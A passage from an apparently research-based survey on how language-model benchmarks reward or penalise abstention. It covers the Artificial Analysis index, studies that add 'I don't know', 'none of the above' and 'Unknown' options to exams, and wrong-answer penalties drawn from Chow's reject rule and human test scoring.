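Net scores would change several comparisons that developers make. On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but its net score is much lower, at −56.2 against −4.8. Kalai and colleagues also ran larger models on SimpleQA without telling the models how answers would be scored. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 49% right, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 37%. Their net scores were 5, 2 and 7 respectively, so Claude Opus 4.5's 12-point deficit in accuracy disappeared.

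One company's net score does not show that developers in general have changed what they report. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as a case where accuracy was still the headline figure for SimpleQA. Publishing a net score also has little effect on incentives if developers still choose models by accuracy.

### The headline tests in late 2026

Artificial Analysis combines its results into a single ranking, the Intelligence Index. In late 2025, the index included the hardest GPQA questions, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and AIME. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME and the coding test LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat described all three as tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

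By late November 2026, the index was at version 5.0.1 and had nine tests. Artificial Analysis gives their weights and marking rules:

| Test | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | Passing set checks and beating other models' work |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | A code change that passes every essential check |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Passing all of a task's tests |
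| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and a low hallucination rate (5%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Passing all of a task's tests |
| CritPt v2 (physics research problems) | 10% | The right answer |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | The right answer |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Completing objectives without breaking a rule |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 5% | Meeting every criterion |

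None of the ten evaluations in the 2025 survey remains in its original form. The only direct successor is HLE-Diamond, a corrected set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and it still gives no credit for abstaining. Models are prompted to give a confidence score with each answer, but this doesn't affect the accuracy that counts towards the index. The test includes 272 questions with images. Models that can't process images get only the text of these questions, but Artificial Analysis still scores these models on all 1,000. If such a model truthfully answers that it can't see the image, it gets no credit, although it could earn a point by guessing.

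AA-Omniscience is the one test in the index that clearly favours abstention over error. Artificial Analysis uses accuracy and the hallucination rate here, not the net score, and gives accuracy twice the weight. This could look like an invitation to guess, but it often isn't. Suppose that a model gets 1,500 of the 3,000 questions right and 750 wrong, and declines the other 750. It could instead answer those 750 with a 40% chance of being right each time:

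| | Declines the 750 | Guesses on the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 100% |
| Net score | 25 | 20 |
| Points towards the Intelligence Index (of 15) | 7.5 | 6.0 |

Guessing adds one point to the index through accuracy but subtracts 2.5 through the hallucination rate. HLE-Diamond, by contrast, rewards guessing. A model that guessed on a quarter of its questions, with the same 40% chance of being right, would gain a point and face no penalty for wrong answers.

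Most of the other tests follow the same pattern as HLE-Diamond. AutomationBench-AA gives zero both to a model that breaks a rule while carrying out a task and to a model that does nothing. AA-Briefcase lets a model abandon a task only if the task is impossible, and its prompt warns against using this option "to escape difficulty". Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the index, where one material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. This rewards a model for leaving out a doubtful claim that the task didn't require, but not for declining the task.

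Most tests in this index therefore still give no credit for "I don't know", with AA-Omniscience as a small exception. None of the nine is a multiple-choice exam, so the claim that leading tests force a choice from a list is not true of this index. Multiple-choice exams remain in use elsewhere. Artificial Analysis runs a multilingual version of MMLU separately, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still has a section on MMLU.

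## What happens when a model may decline to choose

Letting a model decline removes one source of pressure to answer, but the effect depends on what the new option means and how the tester scores it. Researchers have added "none of the above", "I don't know" and similar options to existing exams, usually without stating the penalty for a wrong answer. On medical multiple-choice exams, models seldom chose "I don't know", even when every other option was wrong. On true-or-false logic questions, they chose "Unknown" about a third of the time, although every question had an answer.

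### Three ways to decline

"I don't know" is a statement about the answerer, "none of the above" is about the options, and "cannot be determined" is about the question. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked models which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. He was an Apache. Small changes to this question make each of the three replies the right one:

| Question | Right reply |
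|---|---|
| Of which tribe was Geronimo a chief? (put to someone who never learned it) | "I don't know" |
| Was Geronimo a chief of the Sioux, the Cherokee or the Comanche? | "None of the above" |
| Of which tribe was this chief? | "Cannot be determined" |

Whether "none of the above" or "cannot be determined" is correct doesn't depend on who is answering, so the tester can put either in the answer key before the test begins, and accuracy scoring can reward it. "I don't know" is true of some test-takers and false of others, so a single key for everyone cannot list it as the right answer to an ordinary question.

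Some tests have "I don't know" in the answer key but use it to mean something else. In BBQ's question about the explosion, it means "cannot be determined". MetaMedQA, a medical exam that Griot and colleagues published in 2025, combines the two meanings in one option, "I don't know or cannot answer". The exam has 1,373 questions, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks. It uses questions based on the American medical licensing exam, mixes in some malformed questions and some about fictional medicine, and adds "none of the above" and "I don't know" to the usual four options. A model gets a point for each answer that matches the key.

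The extra option does not remove the incentive to guess. *Jev in Medicine* (2026), an evaluation of a model called Jev, gives the make-up of the answer key: a medical answer is right on 1,096 questions, "none of the above" on 115 and "I don't know" on 162. Suppose a model knows these proportions but has no idea about the question in front of it. Choosing "I don't know" has an expected score of

$$\frac{162}{1373} \approx 0.12,$$

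while picking one of the four medical answers at random has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1096}{1373} \approx 0.20.$$

The honest reply is on the list and sometimes earns a point, but a blind guess still earns more on average.

The model also has to decline in the right format. The scorer in *Medmarks* takes the first letter from A to Z that it finds in a reply and compares it with the key. Read literally, that rule would turn "I don't know" into the answer "I", which is not one of the six options.

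### When the right answer is missing

To choose "none of the above", a model has to reject every answer on the list, which is harder than finding the most plausible one. In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) measured the difference on six existing benchmarks, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro, by replacing one randomly chosen option in each question with "none of the above". The new option was the right answer only when it had replaced the original right answer.

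They tested 18 open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters and put five worked examples before each question, so that the models would usually see at least one case where "none of the above" was right. Average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. The loss varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Original benchmarks | With "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.8% | 67.0% |
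| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.8% | 53.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B was two points behind a model ten times its size on the original questions and twelve points behind on the altered ones. Replacing a random option with "none of the above" on a four-option test removes the right answer from about a quarter of the questions, so a model that never chose "none of the above" would lose about a quarter of its score. Qwen2.5-7B lost 26%, which suggests it made little good use of the new option. The comparison is rough because some of the benchmarks have more than four options.

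Elhady and colleagues left questions unaltered if they ask for the best answer, because removing that answer makes the second best one correct. One of their examples asks which definition best describes media convergence. Without the best definition, another option is still a fair description, so it would be unfair to mark it wrong and "none of the above" right. About 20% of the questions in the MMLU family were of this type.

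That problem affects the interpretation of a larger medical study. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested 17 models, among them GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on three sets of questions:

- MedQA, from the American medical licensing exam;
- MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams;
- JAMA Clinical Challenges, difficult real cases from medical journals, each ending with "What would you do next?"

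Each question appeared once with the right answer among the options and once with "none of the above" in its place. Models were instructed to choose "none of the above" after ruling out everything else. All 17 models did much worse when the right answer was missing. On the journal cases, with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%, and several open models, including all four sizes of Gemma 3, fell below that.

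Guo, Yan and colleagues call the gap between the two conditions a "humility deficit" and report that it generally widens as models get larger. The name may be too harsh for the journal cases, because "What would you do next?" is about the best available step, and a doctor whose first choice was not listed might sensibly pick their second. This might help explain why models chose "none of the above" least often on these cases, but it is a weaker explanation for the licensing and entrance exams, where the gap was also large. The researchers did not examine how close the wrong options were to the right one.

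Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered helped a little, raising the use of "none of the above" by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the journal cases, averaged over the models. In Elhady's experiment, written reasoning hardly changed the loss on the three MMLU benchmarks, which was 5.2 points with it and 5.6 without.

### "I don't know" is less popular than "none of the above"

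Guo, Yan and colleagues also changed the wording of the replacement option. With the same wrong answers on the list, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" in just over 50% of the journal cases, "I don't know" in 25% and "I need assistance" in 20%. The averages across all models followed the same order. The researchers suggest that models become less willing to abstain as the wording gives them less authority.

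A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the options mean different things. If a model has correctly ruled out all three diagnoses, "None of the above" is the accurate answer, and "I don't know" fits less well. Still, either would have been better than a wrong diagnosis, which GPT-5.2 chose in three out of four cases when "I don't know" was the only alternative.

A further experiment offered both options together. The prompt told models to choose "none of the above" if they could confidently rule out the listed answers, and "I don't know" if they were not certain enough to make a diagnosis. The right answer was again missing, and the averages over the 17 models were as follows (the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two):

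| Question set | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 63% | 8% | ~29% |
| MedQA | 52% | 9% | ~39% |
| Journal cases | 71% | 5% | ~24% |

GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time and GPT-4o less than 3%, although the instructions described exactly when to use it. This is better evidence that models avoid expressing doubt than the comparison of wordings is, because a model with high confidence that the answer was missing could give that response instead.

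Guo, Yan and colleagues go further and claim that merely offering "I don't know" leads models to pick more wrong answers, but their detailed results are mixed. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, adding the option raised its error rate by three points on the journal cases and lowered it by two on MedQA. When it reasoned in writing first, the option lowered the error rate by six points on the journal cases and raised it by seven on MedQA. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions from each set, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. The evidence that models ignore the option is much stronger than the evidence that it causes more wrong answers.

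*SATA-BENCH* found a preference for "none of the above" in a different task, where a question has several right answers and the model must find them all. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, had software collect the answers one at a time. The model picks an option, the software removes it from the list and asks again, and after the first pick the list also contains an option for stopping. The software stops when the model chooses that option or is very confident in a pick. In three small models, the wording of the stopping option made a small difference to how often the final set of answers was exactly right:

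| Model | Stopping with "none of the above" | Stopping with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3-7B | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 19.9% | 17.6% |
| Bloomz-7B | 20.2% | 18.0% |

When the stopping option was "I don't know" instead of "none of the above", the models kept picking for longer and collected more wrong answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model would rather choose a wrong answer than admit ignorance. But once a model has found every right answer, "none of the above" accurately describes the remaining options, and "I don't know" is false. All three models also found a slightly larger share of the right answers in the longer runs. The result mainly shows that small models respond to the meaning of the stopping option, which is a reason not to treat the two phrases as interchangeable.

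### MetaMedQA and the effect of a warning

MetaMedQA has questions on which "none of the above" is right and others on which "I don't know" is right, so it can measure the two separately. *Jev in Medicine* reports how often two models chose the right option on each type of question:

| Model | Medical answer is right | "None of the above" is right | "I don't know" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 86.5% | 53.9% | 10.5% |
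| GPT-6 Sol | 94.6% | 73.9% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Sol was better at medicine and at noticing a missing answer, but no better at recognising unanswerable questions. Without reasoning, its figure in the last column was 4.3%. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of the exam with two other OpenAI models, makes the related argument that these abilities are distinct and that a model may have one without another. A single score for "knowing what it doesn't know" would hide such differences.

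The exam includes 100 questions about an organ that does not exist. Jev gave a medical answer to 52 of them, chose "none of the above" for 38 and "I don't know" for 10. The answer key accepts only "I don't know", so the 38 "none of the above" replies scored zero. Rejecting every listed fact about a fictional organ is hardly a mistake, though, and counting those replies as correct would raise Jev's score on these questions from 10 to 48. Jev used "I don't know" only 18 times in the whole exam, and 17 of those answers were correct.

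A test-taker also has reason to assume that an exam question has an answer, and neither Jev nor GPT-6 Sol received a warning that some questions had none. *Jev in Medicine* cites the results of Griot and colleagues for GPT-4o, which recognised 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with a basic prompt and between 44.4% and 51.8% with prompts that warned of them. Much of the failure therefore comes from the assumption that every question has an answer. It is harder to explain in this way why GPT-4o still missed about half of the unanswerable questions after a warning.

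*Could you be wrong* (2025) disputes that these questions measure self-knowledge. It describes asking ChatGPT a question from the exam and following up with "could you be wrong". ChatGPT replied that the question was hypothetical and explained how its answer drew on analogies with real medicine. On this view, the model was playing along with a made-up scenario, as a student might. A single conversation cannot establish how often that happens, but it does show that choosing a medical answer is different from believing the organ exists, and multiple-choice answers cannot be used to distinguish the two. Griot and colleagues acknowledge that such questions "cannot replicate the nuanced decision-making processes required in clinical practice".

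### An "Unknown" option on true-or-false questions

Models can also abstain too much. In the 2026 version of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues added "Unknown" as an option to four-option exams, including MMLU and MedQA, and to logic questions. Each logic question gives a set of statements and asks whether a conclusion is true or false. They drew 500 of these questions from each of two datasets, FLD and FOLIO, and every question had a definite answer.

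They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On the four-option exams, the new option made little difference: accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and no model chose "Unknown" on more than 7.4% of the questions in any exam. On the logic questions, accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The averages for the three models, with the wrong answers worked out from the other figures, were:

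| | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false only | 79.4% | ~20.6% | not offered |
| "Unknown" added | 59.5% | ~6.0% | 34.5% |

The most extreme case was GPT-5.4-nano on FLD. It got 61.9% right when it had to choose and 23.2% right when it could decline. It declined on 69.4% of the questions.

Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation" and argue that the presence of the extra option, rather than real doubt, triggers it. When they replaced the third option, "Unknown", with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", models chose it almost as often, and the rate never moved by more than 6.2 points. One model wrote that it could not determine the answer and would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving the option to a different place in the list or labelling the options A, B and C also changed little. They conclude that models have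 learned to imitate the look of abstention.

The option to decline lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, but it also cut wrong answers by about 14.6 points, from about 21% to about 6% of all questions. When the models did answer, they were right about 91% of the time instead of 79%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does, but accuracy scoring counts only the lost right answers.

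To find out whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues took the questions on which they had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got 66.1% right, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose that they really knew the answer to a share α of these questions and tossed a coin on the rest. Then

$$0.661 = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \alpha), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = 2 \times 0.661 - 1 \approx 0.32.$$

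By this estimate, about a third of the abstentions were on questions the models could answer. The share ranged from 5% (GPT-5.4-nano on FLD) to 67%.

Ling and colleagues describe 32% as a lower bound, but that figure assumes that the models' guesses were right only half the time. A model that was 66% likely to be right on each of these questions would get the same result without knowing any of the answers for certain. If the guesses were somewhat better than chance, say 60% right, the known share would be about 15%. The rerun therefore proves that the models had some useful information about the questions they declined, but not that their doubt was fake.

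The meaning of "Unknown" matters here as well. Suppose the statements are that every club member can swim and that Ana is a member. "Ana can swim" is true, but "Ana can dive" is neither true nor false on this information. FLD and FOLIO label such conclusions "Unknown", although the main experiment left them out. On this kind of question, the option is a verdict about the logic, and a model that fails to find a long proof may wrongly conclude that there isn't one. Three of the findings fit this explanation:

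- When asked why they had abstained, the models blamed the question, not their own ability, at least 94.6% of the time.
- They abstained more often on conclusions that took more steps to prove, though the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.
- On a four-option exam, where questions normally do have an answer, "Unknown" had almost no effect.

It could also explain the "Cerulean" replies, since a model that has rejected both "true" and "false" has only that option left. If so, many of these replies were mistaken claims of "cannot be determined", and it is wrong to count them as "I don't know". Both explanations can be partly right, since a model may give up on a proof sooner when the list includes an option besides "true" and "false".

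Ling and colleagues also claim that the model's reasoning reaches the right answer but the final choice overrides it, though the evidence for this is weaker. They used a separate classifier to identify the conclusion of the written reasoning. When the models had chosen "Unknown", the reasoning pointed to the right answer in 40.6% of cases and the wrong one in 37.4%, which the researchers acknowledge is indistinguishable from an even split.

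In two small versions of Google's Gemma 4, accuracy on FLD rose after instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), along with abstention on answerable questions, which rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. This extra abstention largely disappeared in the versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

### Questions that leave something out

In ordinary use, questions don't come with an "Unknown" option, and the best way to decline is often to ask what the user meant. Sadi and colleagues tested this with 142 factual questions, each written in a full form that had everything needed to answer it and a short form that left out what the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" They registered their hypotheses and scoring rules, then put both forms to five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B.

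| What the model did | Full question | Short question |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Each of the five models declined to answer or asked for clarification on between 31.7% and 35.9% of the short questions. They answered the rest with little warning to the user that they were guessing. Only 27 of those 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to short questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

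The models did not have to pick from a list of options, though the prompt did tell them to "answer the following question accurately and concisely". The answer key for the shortened question was still "Apache", so a model that happened to answer for Geronimo was marked correct. Of the attempted answers, 48% were correct, either through this kind of luck or because the shortened question still contained enough information. Accuracy scoring would give no credit for asking "Which chief do you mean?", even though that is a good reply.

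The human graders made a similar mistake. Against the study's rules, they initially marked most requests for clarification as incorrect and a few as correct. The usual check for agreement between graders did not catch this because, on all 19 requests that two graders had scored, both had made the same error. Sadi and colleagues found the problem in a later review and corrected 247 labels. Of the 239 short-form replies now counted as asking or declining, 238 come from that correction. The new figure follows the registered rules more closely, but a study that had stopped at the agreement check would have reported almost no requests for clarification.

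*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) presents a larger test, with 3,000 questions that a model should not be able to answer. They cover invented people and things, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and details missing from a document given to the model. The expected response is "I don't know" for an event after training ends and "cannot be determined" for a detail missing from the document. According to Ling and colleagues, AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) also tests several reasons for abstaining, including an underspecified question or context.

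Şenol and colleagues sort replies into four groups: abstentions, hedged replies, plain right answers and plain wrong answers. They measure restraint as the share of replies that abstain or hedge, and avoidance of plain falsehoods as the share that are not plain wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 100 replies, of which 30 abstain, 20 hedge, 10 are plain and right, and 40 are plain and wrong. Its restraint is 50%, and its avoidance of plain falsehoods is 60% because that rate also includes the ten right answers.

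Their overall score, which also measures how well stated confidence matches accuracy, ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models. Nearly all the models could find information when a document contained it, so reading ability does not explain the spread. But a model that declined every question in the set would get a perfect mark for restraint, because none of the questions is supposed to be answerable. A direct, correct answer about an obscure fact lowers the same mark. Şenol and colleagues describe these facts as probably hard for a model to recall, not certainly unknown to it.

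Opinion questionnaires differ from tests because their questions have no right answer. A model cannot gain points by guessing, so the pressure to choose comes only from the instruction and the software. In the survey experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, first-token scoring attributed opinions to a model that had declined to give any. The remedy is simply to count refusals as a separate result.

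### Justified and unnecessary abstention

Allowing a model to decline does not ensure that it declines at the right times. Most models still guessed on the medical exams, and in the logic tests models declined when they had a good chance of being right. The abstention rate alone therefore does not prove that a model is knowledgeable or honest. To judge an abstention, a tester needs to know whether the question had an answer and, if it did, how likely the model was to get it right.

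The first requirement means mixing questions that have an answer with questions that do not. Ling and colleagues did this in a follow-up with 600 conclusions that could not be proved either way. The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of them, compared with 34.5% of the answerable ones, so they could tell the two apart to a considerable extent. How far a user can trust an "Unknown" reply still depends on the share of questions that are undecidable. If half were, about 71% of the "Unknown" replies would be correct. If only one in ten were, about 22% would be correct.

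For answerable questions, the tester can ask again and require an answer. If the model does no better than chance on the questions it had declined, declining was justified. If it does as well on them as on the questions it answered the first time, its abstentions are unrelated to whether it can answer correctly. The logic results fall between these two cases. The models were right about 91% of the time on questions they answered the first time, and 66% of the time on questions they had declined and were then made to answer. They had mostly declined the harder questions, but they still did better on them than the 50% expected from guessing.

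Whether a 66% chance of being right is high enough to answer depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, and the researchers who tested added options did not tell the models this. Guo, Yan and colleagues came closest by telling models to choose "I don't know" when not certain enough, but they did not say how certain the models had to be. Without a threshold, a tester can show that a model abstains more often when it doesn't know the answer, but not that it abstains as often as it should.

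## How penalties for wrong answers change the best policy

A penalty for wrong answers supplies the threshold that those experiments lacked. Let a right answer score 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If a test-taker's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer has an expected score of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-L) = p(1+L) - L.$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

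$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The table gives the confidence threshold t for five penalties. It also gives the expected scores for answering A and for picking a letter at random on the glucose question, where the model's probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Answering A | Random letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.20 | −0.50 |
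| 3 | 75% | −1.40 | −2.00 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.00 | −6.50 |

The usual exam penalty is 1/(n − 1) for a question with n options, or 1/3 for four options. With this penalty, a blind guess scores zero on average, but an answer with better odds still gains points. Answering A, at 40%, scores 0.2 on average, and answering B, at 30%, scores about 0.07. The model does better by leaving the question blank only if the penalty exceeds 2/3, as it does on AA-Omniscience, where the penalty L is 1.

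### Credit for abstaining

A tester can set the same confidence threshold t without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which are the scores under a wrong-answer penalty of L = t/(1 − t). This rescaling does not change which response has the highest expected score or how models rank on the same test. For example, a model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 blanks scores 60 − 30 = 30 with a penalty of 3 per wrong answer. With a credit of 0.75 per blank instead, it scores 82.5, and subtracting 0.75 for each of the 100 questions and dividing by 0.25 gives 30 again.

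According to the education research paper *Penalties in multiple-choice and true-false questions*, changing the penalty affects only the reward for unanswered questions. A blank earns the minimum score when there is no penalty and close to the maximum when the penalty is very large. Kalai and colleagues prefer to describe the rule to models as a credit for abstaining because the incentive is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

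### Chow's rule

The idea comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading worn or smudged print as a decision problem, with penalties fixed in advance for each outcome. Highleyman (1962) credited him with the general solution and described the case where all misread characters carry the same penalty, all rejected characters carry a smaller one, and correct readings carry none. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which Kalai and colleagues cite for the practice of penalising errors, gives the best rule for when to reject a character and relates the error rate to the rejection rate.

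*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule, which is to answer only when the most likely option has a probability above 1 − c, where c is the loss for a rejection and the loss for an error is 1. Here, 1 − c is the threshold t. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%, which corresponds to an error penalty of 4.

The rule requires knowing only whether the probability of being right exceeds a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability exceeds 0.8, and whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96 doesn't change the decision. An error penalty therefore removes the bias against abstention but checks calibration only at the threshold. At L = 1, a model that is 97% confident in an answer with a 55% chance of being right makes the same choice as a calibrated model and gets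 the same score.

An overconfident model loses points when its confidence is above the threshold for answering but its accuracy is below it. At L = 1, a model that is 60% confident in answers that are right 40% of the time loses an average of 0.2 points per answer, although its confidence implies a gain of 0.2. If a model's confidence were always 20 percentage points too high, it would do best by answering only when its confidence was above 70%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows more generally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes using different thresholds for different classes of answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, also warns against applying the rule to confidence scores estimated from data.

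### The correction for guessing

Exams for people have used penalties since the early 1900s. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains that critics of the first multiple-choice tests regarded points from guessing as ill-gotten and thought the scores too high compared with those on short-answer tests. Examiners responded with the formula

$$\text{score} = R - \frac{W}{n-1},$$

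where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. For example, a student who gets 25 right and 12 wrong on a 50-question test with five options per question scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. The formula treats the 12 errors as the failures among 15 blind guesses, and takes back the three points that the other guesses presumably earned.

This assumes that students either know the answer or have no idea at all. In practice, they can often rule out an option. Frary calls "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer because the resulting scores don't reasonably estimate what students would have scored without guessing. A student who rules out one of four options on each of 15 questions and guesses among the rest can expect five right answers and ten wrong ones, a gain of 5 − 10/3 ≈ 1.7 points. Even so, the usual instruction for years was not to guess when unsure. The psychometrician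 Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who ignored it would tend to outscore equally able students who obeyed. Later instructions mostly encouraged students to guess after ruling out an option and advised against it only when they had no idea.

Even the later advice gives students who want the highest expected score no reason to leave a blank. The most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%, so choosing it never scores worse on average than abstaining. In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) found it very hard to write adequate formula-scoring instructions for students who are not perfectly rational, or who want something other than the highest expected score. They recommended number-right scoring because it discourages blanks and is less sensitive to students' motives and to how well they judge their own uncertainty.

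There is also a statistical argument for the formula. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, rejected the assumption that students either know the answer or guess blindly, but argued that formula scoring is clearly better under a different assumption. According to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, his 1975 version of the argument was that if students leave blank only the questions on which they would otherwise guess at random, the formula score measures ability more reliably because it contains less luck.

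Evidence on whether students behave this way is mixed. In Frary's summary of the research, a 1977 experiment found that students did better than chance when they went back to questions they had left blank, so they had lost points by skipping some of them. A larger study in 1984 found no evidence of this, though a 1986 reanalysis reached a different conclusion about one phase of the study. Frary concludes that the formula's benefits and harms are generally small. A more recent model described by the Paris School of Economics similarly implies that the two methods measure ability with about the same error, and that both give an inefficient mark for a blank.

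### Who leaves questions blank

A penalty makes the score depend partly on a student's willingness to take a risk. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, participants answered practice questions for an SAT history exam. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but when there was one, women answered significantly fewer than men, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

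*The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) reports that removing these penalties from Chile's national university entrance exam reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. The change also narrowed the gender gap in scores, mainly among high-performing students and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

Skipping more questions does not always lower a group's scores. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Perrone and Funk (2016) gave more than 500 economics students at a Spanish university a final exam with penalties for wrong answers on some questions, and randomly varied which ones. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected how students answered but not their overall scores. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized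 tests* finds that, in Turkish university admissions data, women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track but not in the others.

One reason for the variation may be that skipping a question often lowers the expected score only slightly. Under the four-option formula, a student who has ruled out one option loses about 0.11 points on average by leaving the question blank, while a student who is 70% sure loses 0.6. How much caution lowers a student's score therefore depends on whether the student skips questions they could probably have answered.

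The SAT's old penalty of a quarter of a point was this same correction, since its questions had five options. When the College Board, which runs the test, announced in 2014 that it would drop the penalty from 2016, it said it wanted to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies", according to Education Week (2014). The Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014) reported that officials also wanted the overhaul as a whole to reduce the advantages of expensive private tutoring. Dropping the penalty fits that aim, because a tutor can teach a student when to guess without teaching any of the subject. Competition may also have played a part, since Education Week noted that the rival ACT had overtaken the SAT in reach two years earlier.

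### Which of these objections apply to models

Some objections to penalties are about student welfare. *Check The Scoreboard* says that test anxiety has limited the use of alternative marking schemes in education, but argues that this concern doesn't apply to language models. Penalties might also be unfair to cautious university applicants, but they aren't unfair to cautious models in the same way.

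Penalties also measure boldness as well as knowledge when the test-taker is a language model, but the effect matters differently. On an entrance exam, boldness obscures what the examiner wants to know. Someone choosing a model needs to know how readily it answers when it is likely to be wrong, and its developer can change that through training. Budescu and Bar-Hillel saw people's poor judgement of their own uncertainty as a reason to avoid penalties, but in a model it is a fault that testers want to find and developers can reduce through training. A net score still mixes judgement of uncertainty with knowledge.

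The College Board's worry about strategy is harder to dismiss, because a developer who knows that a leaderboard uses L = 1 could train a model to decline whole categories of difficult questions. That would raise the model's score without making it any better at telling which of its answers within a category are right.

A penalty also has no effect on the ranking if nobody abstains. When a model answers all N questions, its score is

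$$R - L(N - R) = (1+L)R - LN,$$

which puts models in the same order as R, the number of right answers. This may be part of the reason why *Check The Scoreboard* found that negative marking ranked 31 models in nearly the same order as accuracy did. Whether models abstain more when told about a penalty is a separate, empirical question.

The two settings differ most in the purpose of the penalty. An examiner sets L at 1/(n − 1) to cancel the gains from blind guessing. That value depends on the number of options and not on the harm of an error, because nobody relies on a test-taker's SAT answers. A model's wrong answer can mislead a user, so L should reflect how much worse an error is than no answer.

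### No single penalty suits every use

Kalai and colleagues doubt that one penalty suits every situation, because the harm of an error depends on the context. They consider an invented elevator capacity limit worse than an invented expansion of an acronym, and an overestimate on a capacity sign worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. A benchmark with a single value of L gives all of these errors the same penalty.

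The choice of L can also change which model ranks first. The next table shows scores per 100 questions, under different penalties, for two older models that Wei and colleagues tested on SimpleQA. GPT-4o got 60.8% of the questions wrong and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 36.1% wrong.

| Penalty L | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.2 | 28.9 |
| 1/3 | 17.9 | 16.9 |
| 1 | −22.6 | −7.2 |
| 3 | −144.2 | −79.4 |

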